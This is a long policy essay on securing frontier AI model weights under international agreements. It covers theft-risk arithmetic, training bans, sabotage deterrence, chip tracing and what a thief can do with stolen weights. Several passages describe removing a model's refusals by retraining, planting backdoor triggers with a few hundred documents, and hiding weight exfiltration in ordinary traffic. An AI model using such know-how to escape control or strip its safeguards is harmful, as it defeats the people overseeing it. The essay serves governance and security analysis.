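Refusing a state a copy prevents theft from that state, but the state may then acquire a model that isn't subject to any rules. To compare the two risks, suppose three secure holders each have a yearly theft risk of 2 percent, and a fourth state wants frontier weights. The figures in this table are invented, and the middle column gives the chance that the fourth state causes a dangerous copy to end up outside the agreement.

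| Treatment of the fourth state | Yearly risk it adds | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a copy and protects it poorly | 30% | 34.1% |
| Gets a copy after reaching the security floor | 5% | 10.6% |
| Gets no copy and has little ability to build or steal one | 5% | 10.6% |
| Gets no copy but is able and determined to obtain one | 40% | 43.5% |
| Gets remote access, which makes it less determined | 10% | 15.3% |

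Exclusion lowers the total if the state is less likely to build its own model than to lose one that the parties gave it. This comparison assumes that the two outcomes are equally harmful, but they may not be. A state that trains its own frontier model also knows how to train the next one, whereas a thief with a stolen file may not. If the parties consider a home-built model twice as harmful as a theft, excluding the state with the 30 percent risk makes sense only if its chance of building a model is below 15 percent. But if the state is careful and friendly, its own model might be much less harmful than a theft.

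The length of the agreement also matters. A holder with a 30 percent chance of losing its copy each year has a 97 percent chance of losing it within ten years. An excluded state might need several years to build a model, and that delay could be enough if the agreement has to last only a decade. A halt of several decades would give the same state more time to find chips and engineers.

Excluding most countries from holding frontier weights probably lowers the risk, since they have few advanced chips and no company near the frontier. Trying to exclude China or the United States would almost certainly raise the risk, because both already have frontier models and strong intelligence services.

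The difficult cases are countries in between, such as France, Japan or South Korea. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that such countries could build competitive frontier models if they pooled their computing power, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. Astral Codex Ten takes the opposite view, that no country besides the United States and China can do much with AI. Both could be right under different conditions. The blueprint relies on computing capacity that these countries plan to acquire, and Plan A would put the supply of new chips under American and Chinese control. If that control were weak, excluding middle powers would give them a reason to work together against the agreement.

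Remote access is usually the better offer to countries that don't hold frontier weights. It gives them most of the economic benefit without a copy of the weights, and it weakens the domestic case for an expensive national programme. It won't satisfy a government that wants a model for military or intelligence work, because that government would have to send its secrets to a foreign data centre.

### Is it fair to the states left out?

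A limit on holders favours the countries that reached the frontier first. India made a similar complaint about the NPT, which would have required it to forgo a weapon that five other countries kept. The five promised in return to negotiate towards disarmament, and more than half a century later all of them still have nuclear weapons. Governments that remember this will be suspicious of a promise to share AI's benefits later.

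Supporters of a limit can reply that people benefit from using a model rather than from holding its weights, and that a theft would endanger poor countries too. The strength of this reply depends on how much access countries without the weights receive. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and Clare, 2025) warns that the benefits of advanced AI may not spread widely by default. Plan A's promised share of wealth partly addresses that concern, but observers, who have little voting power, could do little if the United States and China later reduced the share.

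An agreement could make the promise more credible by giving each state access to models from both American and Chinese companies, so that neither government alone could cut it off. It could also forbid suspending access for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a trade dispute, and let any state that meets the security floor apply to host weights. This last provision would add some holders, but eligibility would depend on security rather than on which states held weights first.

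### Concentrated power

Having fewer holders also gives each one more power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would open some paths to authoritarian control, though they expect the danger to be smaller than on the current course. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo warned against letting a few chief executives or one president control the most capable AIs. For this reason, Plan A lets more developers reach the frontier, even though more holders would usually raise the risk of theft.

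*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, questions whether the plan would prevent abuse. It argues that Plan A explains in detail how the two governments would watch each other's computing but has no procedure for deciding what to allow, so the countries with the most bargaining power would get their way. It also objects that governments would have physical access to nearly everything people ask AIs to do. Kokotajlo replied that transparency without a decision procedure would still improve on the present situation, and that surveillance would be a greater danger if there were fewer frontier companies and the public knew less about how they train their models. Another commenter answered that the governments carrying out Plan A could simply drop its privacy protections. Kokotajlo conceded that the AI Futures Project has no firm guarantee against this,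 but said the same was true of the rival plans.

A country can vote without holding a copy of the weights, which makes part of the problem easier to solve. Scher and colleagues would start with a two-member council, while the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. The larger council would spread authority without creating more copies of the weights to steal. But it could not physically stop a government from seizing a data centre on its own territory.

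Keeping sites in rival countries would give some protection against a monopoly, since no single government could then seize every copy. If each site had a 2 percent yearly risk of theft, the total risk would be about 4 percent with one site in each of two countries and about 8 percent with one in each of four. Parties that fear a monopoly more than a theft might accept the higher risk.

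## The case for agreements that do not depend on secure weights

If two sites each have a 2 percent yearly risk of theft, the chance that at least one loses a copy of the weights within ten years is 33 percent. With four such sites, it is 55 percent. A security floor, help for weaker parties and a limit on the number of holders can lower these figures, but an agreement that fails after a single theft is still risky. Some researchers therefore want the parties to assume that a theft will happen and limit the harm it can do. The parties could stop anyone from training more dangerous models, monitor the chips a thief would need, or deter violators by threatening to sabotage their projects.

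### The argument from inevitable theft

*AI Security Priorities* describes protecting weights from the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. Even the best trusted execution environments, which seal data inside a protected part of a chip, depend on dozens of other components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. If there are 40 components, and a thief has a 0.5 percent chance of breaking each one in a given year, the chance that at least one is broken that year is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or 18 percent. Even a single holder therefore has a weakest-link problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

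Even SL5, as Thiergart and colleagues describe it, is only a plausible defence. In an online debate about SL5, one participant hoped for an 80 to 90 percent chance of withstanding a top-priority state operation for two years. A security practitioner replied that nobody should expect to protect a file in use for that long. The practitioner also doubted that any company would accept strict enough measures, because these would practically shut the company down and leave the field to less careful rivals.

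Even the optimistic estimates support planning for a theft. A holder with an 80 to 90 percent chance of avoiding theft for two years has a 33 to 59 percent chance of avoiding it for ten. The chance that three such holders all avoid it for ten years is only 4 to 21 percent. These figures assume that a state keeps up a top-priority operation against each holder for the whole decade, which would be expensive even for a large intelligence service.

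### Never training the most dangerous models

MIRI proposes ensuring that the most dangerous weights never exist. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) applies this to any "catastrophically dangerous" model, meaning one that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to develop a model that does, or be modified to do either. An AI system that can automate AI research would qualify even if it were otherwise harmless.

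Barnett argues that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but that the finished model can run on just a few. Once the model exists, nobody can prove that it is gone. Training spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions. Someone could also extract the weights from secure hardware through side channels, such as the chips' power use, and the developer could do this more easily than an outsider. Surveillance that begins after training may come too late, because a thief may already have the weights.

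In the earlier formula for a thief who tries everyone, this policy reduces the number of holders of the dangerous capability to zero, so the risk of its theft is also zero, however badly companies guard their weaker models. The remaining risk is that somebody trains a dangerous model in secret, so the parties would rely on controlling chips rather than protecting files. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement around this idea, and write that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained".

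Chip controls would also limit what outsiders could do with existing models. MIRI expects that non-parties without many advanced chips could not run high-end models at a competitive cost, and that their stock of useful chips would shrink as they wore out. This would hamper a company selling AI services more than a government that wanted a stolen model for hacking or weapons research, because the government could accept the expense.

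One weakness of the policy is that training keeps getting more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years, and at the higher rate in less than 14 months. This is why MIRI also wants to restrict research. Such an agreement depends less on secure weights, but it requires controlling what researchers discover and publish, which may be as hard as securing weights.

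The other weakness is that the policy works only if nobody has trained such a model yet. In August 2026 Barnett judged that existing systems were not catastrophically dangerous, but wrote that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or how to measure whether it has become that dangerous. One new model could overturn the judgement. If that happened, Barnett would fall back on monitoring how the developer runs the model and watching for attempts to take the weights out, which would make weight security essential again.

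### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on threats instead. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one state appears close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the project. Every government knows this, which should deter them all from trying. A rival could begin by stealing information or deleting code, then attack data centres or their power plants, first with software and later with weapons. The most extreme steps would be to attack many data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

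MAIM works only if data centres remain vulnerable. The three authors compare it to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could shield itself from retaliation. They consider security against a superpower implausible and think that pursuing it would make escalation more likely. They still want weights protected from terrorists and other rogue groups, because threats may not deter them.

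According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), this approach needs security strong enough to stop theft by non-state groups but weak enough for governments to see and sabotage each other's progress. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, far below an SL5 floor. Barnett and Scher also raise the possibility of a treaty that bans data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

However, protecting a site against theft does not always protect it against sabotage. A site that lets out very little data still needs power lines and cooling, which a rival can attack. Plan A deliberately uses this vulnerability by putting new American computing capacity in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and new Chinese capacity in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. If the deal collapsed, each owner would be expected to destroy its chips before the other side could seize them.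 Guards could closely protect the weights at such a site without making the site itself defensible.

SL5 conflicts with deterrence mainly because it limits spying and cyberattacks. Its isolated network would make it much harder for a rival to monitor a project or quietly corrupt a training run. A government that wanted to stop the project might then have to start with a physical attack. Barnett and Scher recommend avoiding such large jumps in severity, because deterrence is more stable when governments can respond in small steps. Agreed inspections could replace some of the spying, but not the milder forms of sabotage.

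Critics doubt that the threats would work even against poorly defended sites. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption, that there is some level of progress rivals can detect and interrupt in time to prevent superhuman AI. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and, like other critics, has argued that powerful states may lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures. Defenders of MAIM answer in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that national security officials will understand the stakes. They argue that if a state let AI systems design their own successors with minimal human oversight, even its allies would feel threatened, because the result might be uncontrollable.

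*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that better chips and algorithms will probably make it temporary. The paper concedes that an open race would also raise the risk of escalation.

Deterrence is least useful against a thief who only wants to run the stolen model. The victim may not know about the theft, and a few chips in an ordinary building are a less obvious target than a large training site. The threat of sabotage could discourage the thief from training a much stronger successor while doing little to stop the use of the stolen copy.

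### Does security encourage a race?

If the loser of an AI race can steal the winner's weights, the winner's lead will not last long. Theft therefore makes winning less valuable and losing less harmful. Better security reverses both effects and gives each state more reason to race. People who make this argument present the stronger incentive to race as a possible side effect of security, and do not claim that security does more harm than good.

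For example, suppose that being the only state with a powerful model is worth 100, being without it is worth 0, and each state gets 40 if the loser steals a copy. If the chance of theft is q, the expected difference between winning and losing is 100 × (1 − q), which is 20 when the chance of theft is 80 percent and 90 when it is 10 percent. In a standard model of contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and two equal rivals each spend a quarter of that difference. Better security that cut the chance of theft from 80 to 10 percent would therefore raise each side's spending from 5 to 22.5.

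*AI Security Priorities* warns of the opposite, that theft could make race dynamics worse. Both effects are possible. Poor security may discourage a state from spending heavily on a lead it can't keep, while a theft that wipes out an existing lead may push the former leader to speed up. Companies also race for customers, who will mostly keep paying for a model even if a foreign government has stolen it.

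Under an agreement, the racing argument concerns the temptation to cheat. If country B secretly trains a forbidden model and guards it well, country A can't catch up by stealing it, so B gains more from cheating. But B would protect a secret project whether or not the agreement required it to. A common security floor would mainly improve security at the holders that comply, making it harder for B to start from a stolen model. The racing argument is therefore much stronger without an agreement than with one.

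### What Plan A would keep secret

Plan A's security floor covers only weights. The AI Futures Project, which designed the plan, considers three regimes for everything else. A fourth option, banning large-scale AI research as MIRI proposes, would leave few new secrets to protect.

They favour total research transparency, in which nearly all code, algorithms and experimental results would be open to the public, while the weights and some of the training data stayed inside the data centres. Outsiders could buy computing time there and run experiments on unfinished models, but could not take the models away. In filtered transparency, researchers work inside a secure area, and the public sees only reports that both the United States and China have approved. The researchers can still go home and share what they remember. Algorithmic security addresses this risk by keeping researchers and auditors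 on site for long periods, with almost no communication to the outside.

The designers made rough guesses at how much progress would reach covert projects under each regime, while noting that they are not security experts. They assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from the computation used in training, which a thief gets by stealing weights. The calculation is therefore

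total leaked = 0.5 × share of algorithms and data leaked + 0.5 × share of weights leaked.

| Regime | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total leaked | Safety-relevant information available to the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

A table heading in the designers' LessWrong post describes 67, 47 and 14 percent as the share of algorithms and data "defended", but these figures are the share leaked. The plan's separate description of the three regimes says these percentages are leaked, and only that reading produces the published totals. If the heading were right, the totals would be about 22, 27 and 43 percent, and the regime with the most secrecy would leak the most.

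The designers accept the larger leak partly because algorithms that researchers remember are very hard to keep secret. Openness would also let outside experts challenge a company's safety claims, and would make it harder for companies or governments to give an AI hidden loyalties. It would weaken the commercial reason to develop riskier methods, since competitors could copy them at once. The designers would slow algorithmic progress through regulation and rely more on chips, which are easier to guard. They worry more about bad regulation and a collapse of the deal than about cheating. They estimate about a 50 percent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, and about a 20 percent chance that a covert project overtakes it.

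Publishing the weights would add little to this scrutiny, because outsiders could already test the models inside the data centres. It would also help covert projects far more than publishing algorithms does. Under the designers' formula, total research transparency would leak 83.5 percent of progress if the weights were public and 38.5 percent if a tenth of them leaked. The designers do not think a leak of weights would necessarily be fatal, but they expect weight security to become necessary once models match top human experts.

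The formula still understates the damage from stolen weights, because a finished model already contains the benefit of the algorithms that produced it. If a stolen model counts as all of the progress up to that point, the first total rises only from 38.5 to about 40 percent, because the designers assume that most weights stay secure. If the pessimists about security are right and nearly all weights leak, covert projects will have the models under any of the three regimes. Keeping algorithms secret would then protect only the methods for building the next models.

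Much therefore depends on the limit on outgoing data. Under total research transparency, that limit is about one megabyte a second, which is enough to send out a two-terabyte model in 23 days. But the plan would copy all outgoing data to a public record, so the thief would have to hide the weights in ordinary traffic. If the weights made up 1 percent of that traffic, sending them would take more than six years.

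### Limits on use and limits on theft

Most supporters of these alternatives still want secure weights. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compared five plans for halting or restricting AI, including *Superintelligence Strategy*. They note that authorities could keep dangerous models from spreading by preventing their training, but conclude that most of the plans also need security and limits on open release, because control could become impossible once a model had spread.

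Suppose a model's weights have an 80 percent chance of being stolen within ten years, and a thief has a 50 percent chance of finding enough chips to use the model dangerously. The combined risk is 40 percent. Halving either chance lowers the risk to 20 percent, and halving both lowers it to 10 percent. Whichever measure is taken second removes fewer percentage points, so parties with a limited budget should begin with the cheaper one.

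Security also makes chip control easier. As long as no dangerous model has leaked, inspectors can concentrate on clusters large enough for training. After a theft, they would have to watch every cluster that could run the stolen model, including the small ones that MIRI's draft exempts.

Chip control helps security in return by making a stolen model less useful. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if future capability comes mainly from spending more computation on running a model, a thief will still have to pay most of the cost of that capability. In Varian's contest between attacker and defender, the attacker gives up when the prize isn't worth the effort. If the parties controlled the chips well enough, some states might no longer think it worthwhile to spend a billion dollars on stealing the weights.

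## How much a stolen copy gives a defector

The last premise of the weakest-link argument is that an agreement no longer protects its members from anyone who has a copy of the model. Whether that is true depends on what the thief wants the model for and what else the thief has. A state that can't get the chips to run a stolen model gains very little from it, while a state with a hidden data centre could be using it within days. The premise implies that both are equally dangerous.

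### Five uses of a stolen model

The table gives rough requirements for a two-terabyte model and Nvidia H100 chips.

| Use | Chips | Staff and software |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | About 30, to hold the weights in memory | A few engineers, and software that fits the model's design |
| Remove its safeguards | Usually not many more | Someone who has retrained models before, and a set of example answers |
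| Train it for a particular task | Dozens to thousands | Specialists in the task, and suitable data |
| Distil it into a smaller model | Hundreds or more | A team that has trained models before |
| Speed up AI research | As many as possible, because experiments need chips too | Researchers, and training code that the file doesn't contain |

The stolen file holds the weights but not the program that runs them. With some changes, free software can run many common model designs. The thief would need longer to run an unusual design or one built for Google's own chips.

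Many safeguards are separate programs that check what customers ask and what the model answers, so a thief can run the model without them. The model will still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a modest amount of further training can usually remove those refusals. Barnett and colleagues list two possible defences, which are models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses and models that run only on particular hardware. They rate both at low readiness, which on their scale means not even a working prototype exists.

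Building a stronger successor is much harder, since the thief also needs a lot of computing power and the developer's methods, which RAND describes as spread across code, documents and people. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between research and running models for users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A covert project would similarly have to divide its computing power between running copies of the stolen model and testing the ideas those copies produce.

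### How many chips could a state hide?

The AI Futures Project, which designed Plan A, expects that the United States and China could trace about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that the two countries could find the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The designers' median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI compute. They think an American project could divert a similar share, though they have studied that case less closely, and it is possible that neither government will try. One designer estimates a 20 percent chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, including cases where the project only comes close enough to force the parties to react.

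This figure isn't higher mainly because the scenario's covert project has the equivalent of only about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten, even a project with all of the untraced 1.5 percent would need more than a decade before its AI could rapidly improve itself. But Plan A also assumes that most weights stay secure. A project that stole the deal's best model could need far less time because it would skip much of the work.

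The 98.5 percent estimate is plausible if companies open their records. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Outsiders can locate much less without those records. The data behind *Largest AI Data Center* covered 26 percent of the world's compute in March 2026.

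Smuggling is the main reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total AI compute and about 3 percent of all AI compute sold worldwide. That 3 percent is twice the share the designers expect to go untraced. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, a count it considers almost certainly too low. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found that estimates vary so much that it recommends that the US government require checks on cloud customers.

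A smuggled chip may be running in a Chinese data centre that inspectors could visit, so it isn't necessarily hidden. The larger problem is that the governments providing the records could falsify them. One online commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan noted that the American and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders could.

### From chips to working copies

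The number of copies a covert project could run follows from its share of world compute, with these assumptions:

- **World total:** 20.2 million H100-equivalents on March 31, 2026, the figure in *Largest AI Data Center*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales at about 20 million by the end of 2025, with only 12 to 16 million operating by then.
- **Hidden share:** 0.5 percent, or about 100,000, all of them actual H100s in working order, with enough electricity and fast connections.
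- **Model:** two trillion weights at one byte each, of which 100 billion are active for each token. That is about the same proportion as in DeepSeek-R1.
- **Memory:** 32 chips per copy. At 80 gigabytes each, 25 chips hold the weights, and the rest of the memory holds the text the model is working on.
- **Speed:** 4 × 10¹³ useful operations a second per chip. This is a tenth of the training rate used earlier, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory when they write text.
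- **Output:** 50 tokens a second for each instance, meaning each separate conversation or task.

Each copy of the model needs 32 chips, so the project's 100,000 chips could hold 3,125 copies. Each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so a chip produces 200 tokens a second and a group of 32 produces 6,400. That is enough for one copy to run 128 instances at once, at 50 tokens a second each, and for the whole project to run 400,000.

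The result depends most on the number of active weights. If the model used all its weights for every token, the project could run only 20,000 instances. Different chips would also change the result, because an H100-equivalent measures a chip's theoretical peak number of operations, not its memory, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. Newer chips would probably do better than the calculation suggests. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew much faster than its raw compute, which grew 2.6-fold.

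Epoch AI expected world compute to roughly triple during 2026. At that rate, 0.5 percent of it would be about 300,000 chips by the end of the year, enough to run 1.2 million instances.

A hundred thousand H100s is about what OpenAI used at the end of 2023, and 6 percent of what it used two years later. This is small for a leading company but large for a secret project. At the training rate used earlier, a covert project with that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so it could have trained country A's model itself if its engineers knew how. Stealing the model would save the project a month of chip time and the failed experiments, and it would not need the expertise to train the model.

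### A large state, a small state and a criminal group

The next table applies the same assumptions to three thieves, whose chip numbers are illustrative.

| Thief | H100s | Instances at once | Time to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model | Time to train a 10²⁷ FLOP model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large state with a hidden project | 100,000 | 400,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| Small state | 1,000 | About 4,000 | 8 years | 79 years |
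| Criminal group | 32 | 128 | 250 years | 2,500 years |

A large state can do the most with a stolen model but has the least need to steal one. Theft gives a small state or a criminal group a model that it could never match in any useful time by training its own, though it can't run the stolen model on a large scale.

A few dozen instances would be enough for many harmful purposes. They could search for software flaws day and night, or help a small team with a biological weapon. If an H100 costs $25,000, the criminal group's 32 chips would cost $800,000, which is within the $1 million that RAND allows an SL3 attacker. Renting would be cheaper, though the cloud company might notice.

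The small state could also use the stolen model to train a smaller one for wider use. With its 1,000 chips, it could generate a trillion tokens of text from the stolen model in about two months. Training a model with 10 billion weights on that text would take 6 × 10²² operations, at the usual six per weight per token, which the same chips could complete in less than two days. The smaller model would be weaker, but it would run on a single chip.

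A large state may not have to hide its chips. About 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. China could use around two million H100-equivalents instead of 100,000 if it ran a stolen model in its declared data centres and inspectors mistook this for permitted use. To detect this, inspectors would need to know which model a chip is running, not just whether it is training one.

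The premise therefore holds best for an agreement meant to prevent misuse, because even the criminal group can do serious harm with a capable model. It is weaker for an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence, because a thief needs enough chips to build something better than the stolen model, and few defectors have that many. The number needed depends on what everyone else is doing. Under Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 chips competes with legal projects that have many millions. If the parties had instead dismantled most of the world's chips, the same project might be the largest on Earth.

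### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

A stolen model is useful to a thief only while it is better than what the thief could get without stealing. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission in April that Chinese models had tended to trail the American leaders by about six months. Chinese companies also lead in open-weight models, many of which anyone can download. If that lag holds, a thief who takes the best American model has about six months before a free model matches it. If the thief needs two months to get the stolen copy working, it is useful for only about four months.

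The frontier can move even faster than that. GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities until November 9, 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 beat it 174 points to 169. A copy of Astra stolen in October would have been second best within weeks, though still ahead of the open-weight models.

A pause stops this loss of value, because it holds back open-weight developers as well as the frontier companies. A six-month gap at signing could then last for years. Under MIRI's agreement, more efficient training methods could let legal models catch up with a 10²⁶ FLOP model within about four years, so a stolen model keeps its lead longer if the limits on research are more effective.

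The timing of a theft matters more under Plan A. A model stolen in the early 2030s would soon fall behind, because both countries keep raising the limit on capabilities. A model stolen at the start of the mid-2030s pause could remain at the frontier for about ten years, compared with the six months a thief can expect today.

Some uses of a stolen model lose value even during a pause. Once defenders have used the same model to find and fix flaws in their software, the thief has fewer left to exploit. But repairs can take a long time. Lohn notes that some systems are hard to shut down for an update, and that AI companies hold lists of thousands of unfixed flaws. A thief who breaks in for the weights might also take those lists. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen stays useful longer, because the human body can't be updated like software.

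### Would the thief pass it on?

The claim that one theft helps every defector assumes that the copy spreads, since a thief could keep the model to itself and be the only defector to benefit.

An intelligence service that steals a model has good reasons not to share it, since every additional user reduces the service's advantage and a copy that turns up elsewhere could reveal the theft. A developer can train a model to give a distinctive answer to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model that appears online. The victim might respond with sanctions or close the security gap that the thief hoped to use again.

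Criminals have more reason to sell. But their customers can make copies too, so the price would fall quickly after the first few sales. A criminal group might therefore sell to one rich buyer, or to several at once before the sales become known. An activist who believes everyone should have access to AI would just publish the file.

A developer can withdraw a model only from its own servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to make Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 available to any foreign person. Because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, it disabled both models worldwide, but a stolen copy would have kept running.

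Even a thief who wants to keep a stolen copy secret may fail. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency. A month later, the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used one of those tools to disable computers around the world. Khan's stolen centrifuge designs likewise spread well beyond Pakistan.

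The thief therefore becomes another holder, but one that no security floor covers. If it has a 10 percent chance each year of losing or selling its copy, the chance that the model spreads further is 65 percent within ten years but only about 5 percent within six months. While the frontier is moving, a stolen model will often be out of date before it reaches a second defector, but under a long pause it probably won't be.

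### Getting the capability without a theft

A defector may be able to get much of the capability of a stolen copy by distillation, using access any customer can buy. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused China of using the outputs of American models to train Chinese copies, according to Lohn. It isn't clear how to prohibit this, because a company can do it through ordinary use of the model.

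Distillation is a common technique, but its legal status is unclear when a rival does it without permission. Lohn told the commission that unauthorized distillation may not violate American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models to build competitors, but breaching those terms is not a crime.

Lohn leaves open how much of China's progress in AI comes from copying American technology, and describes recruiting researchers and smuggling chips as other ways of acquiring it. If much of the progress comes from distillation, blocking distillation would widen the gap between Chinese and American models and make stolen weights more valuable. Better controls on customers would therefore need to come with better protection for the weights.

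Distillation can't fully replace theft. It requires a training run, which inspectors might notice, and the resulting model is usually weaker than the original. Distillation also doesn't work on a model that the developer keeps to itself. Lohn gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was not publicly available in April 2026. A government that wanted to know what Mythos could do would have had to steal it.

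Open-weight models are an even easier substitute. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, attacked recent versions of the Firefox browser. It studied published security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws they repaired. Without human help, it broke into six versions for about $1,000 each. It could then read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page it had built. The same approach failed against Chrome, though the researchers thought better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

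A criminal group that wants to attack Firefox users therefore has little reason to steal a frontier model. The theft would be worthwhile only for tasks that open-weight models can't yet do, which may include attacking Chrome. As open-weight models improve, there will be fewer such tasks, unless frontier models improve at least as quickly.

China may also want stolen models less than Americans assume. Lohn describes China's incentives as mixed. Its internet controls block American AI services, and Lohn thinks the government may fear that foreign models carry hidden instructions. Researchers have planted hidden triggers in models by using as few as 250 training documents. A military that stole an American model would have the same worry, since nobody can yet search trillions of weights and be sure they contain no trap. It might still use the model to find software flaws, because engineers can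 test each result, but not to control weapons.

### What would settle the question

A developer could test how hard a stolen model is to use. It could give ten outside engineers 32 chips and the weights of a retired model inside a secure building, without the code or instructions, and measure how long they take to run the model and remove its refusals. If they need only a week, the weights are most of what a thief needs, but if they need a year, a model taken in an ordinary theft would often be obsolete before the thief could use it.

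Testers could also measure how much a frontier model adds over a free one. They could remove the safeguards from the best closed model and the best open-weight model, then give both the same dangerous tasks and the same number of chips. They could start by repeating the Chrome attack with a frontier model. The results would differ by subject, so theft might add a great deal in biology and very little in hacking.

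Inspectors could test the 98.5 percent estimate by picking a few thousand chips at random from Nvidia's sales records and trying to find each one. If they found only 95 percent of the chips in a cooperating country, the worldwide estimate would be too high.

The hardest thing to measure is how much a stolen model would speed up a covert project's own research. Companies could estimate this by comparing two teams with the same number of chips, one using a frontier model and the other a freely available one. A small difference would suggest that a shortage of chips would hold a covert project back even if it stole a frontier model. If the team with the frontier model worked five times as fast, a covert project that expected to need ten years could finish in two by stealing that model.

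## How secure the holders are, and how far apart

How easily a covert project could steal such a model depends on who has copies and how well they guard them. Nobody publishes a full list of holders. The table shows the main kinds of holder in late 2026.

| Kind of holder | Examples | Why it has copies | What outsiders know about its security |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developers | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | They train the models | Published policies and a few incidents |
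| Cloud companies | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | They run developers' models for customers | Policies that mostly cover their own models |
| Data centres abroad | American cloud companies' sites in Europe and Asia | They serve customers nearby | Little |
| Chinese developers | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | They train the models | Very little |
| Governments | The US National Security Agency (NSA) | They use models for secret work | Almost nothing |

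Lohn estimated that Chinese models trail the American leaders by about six months. If so, Chinese developers may not hold frontier weights in the strict sense. They also publish many of their models. But an agreement would have to cover the models they keep private, because those could catch up quickly if American companies stopped first.

The NSA has permission to keep using Anthropic's Claude Mythos on classified networks, as The Next Web (2026) reported in June. Such networks are cut off from the public internet, so a copy of the weights is presumably stored on them, held by either the agency or a contractor that runs its computers.

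A single developer can also have well-guarded and badly guarded copies of its weights. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, but expected this to become rarer.

### The F-35 and its contractors

The easiest way to steal a model may be to start by breaking into a company that has never had a copy. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish gives the F-35 fighter jet as an example. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and used to work on security at Anthropic. By his figure, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the plane's intellectual property alone. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies on the project and used that access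 to reach others. They stole many of the plans, which China used to build a similar fighter.

A thief could get a model's weights from a single cloud company that runs it, because that company has the whole file, whereas the thieves who took the F-35's design had to collect it in pieces because most of the contractors had only part of it. A country with stolen weights also needs only chips and a few engineers to use them, while a country with stolen plans still has to learn to build the plane.

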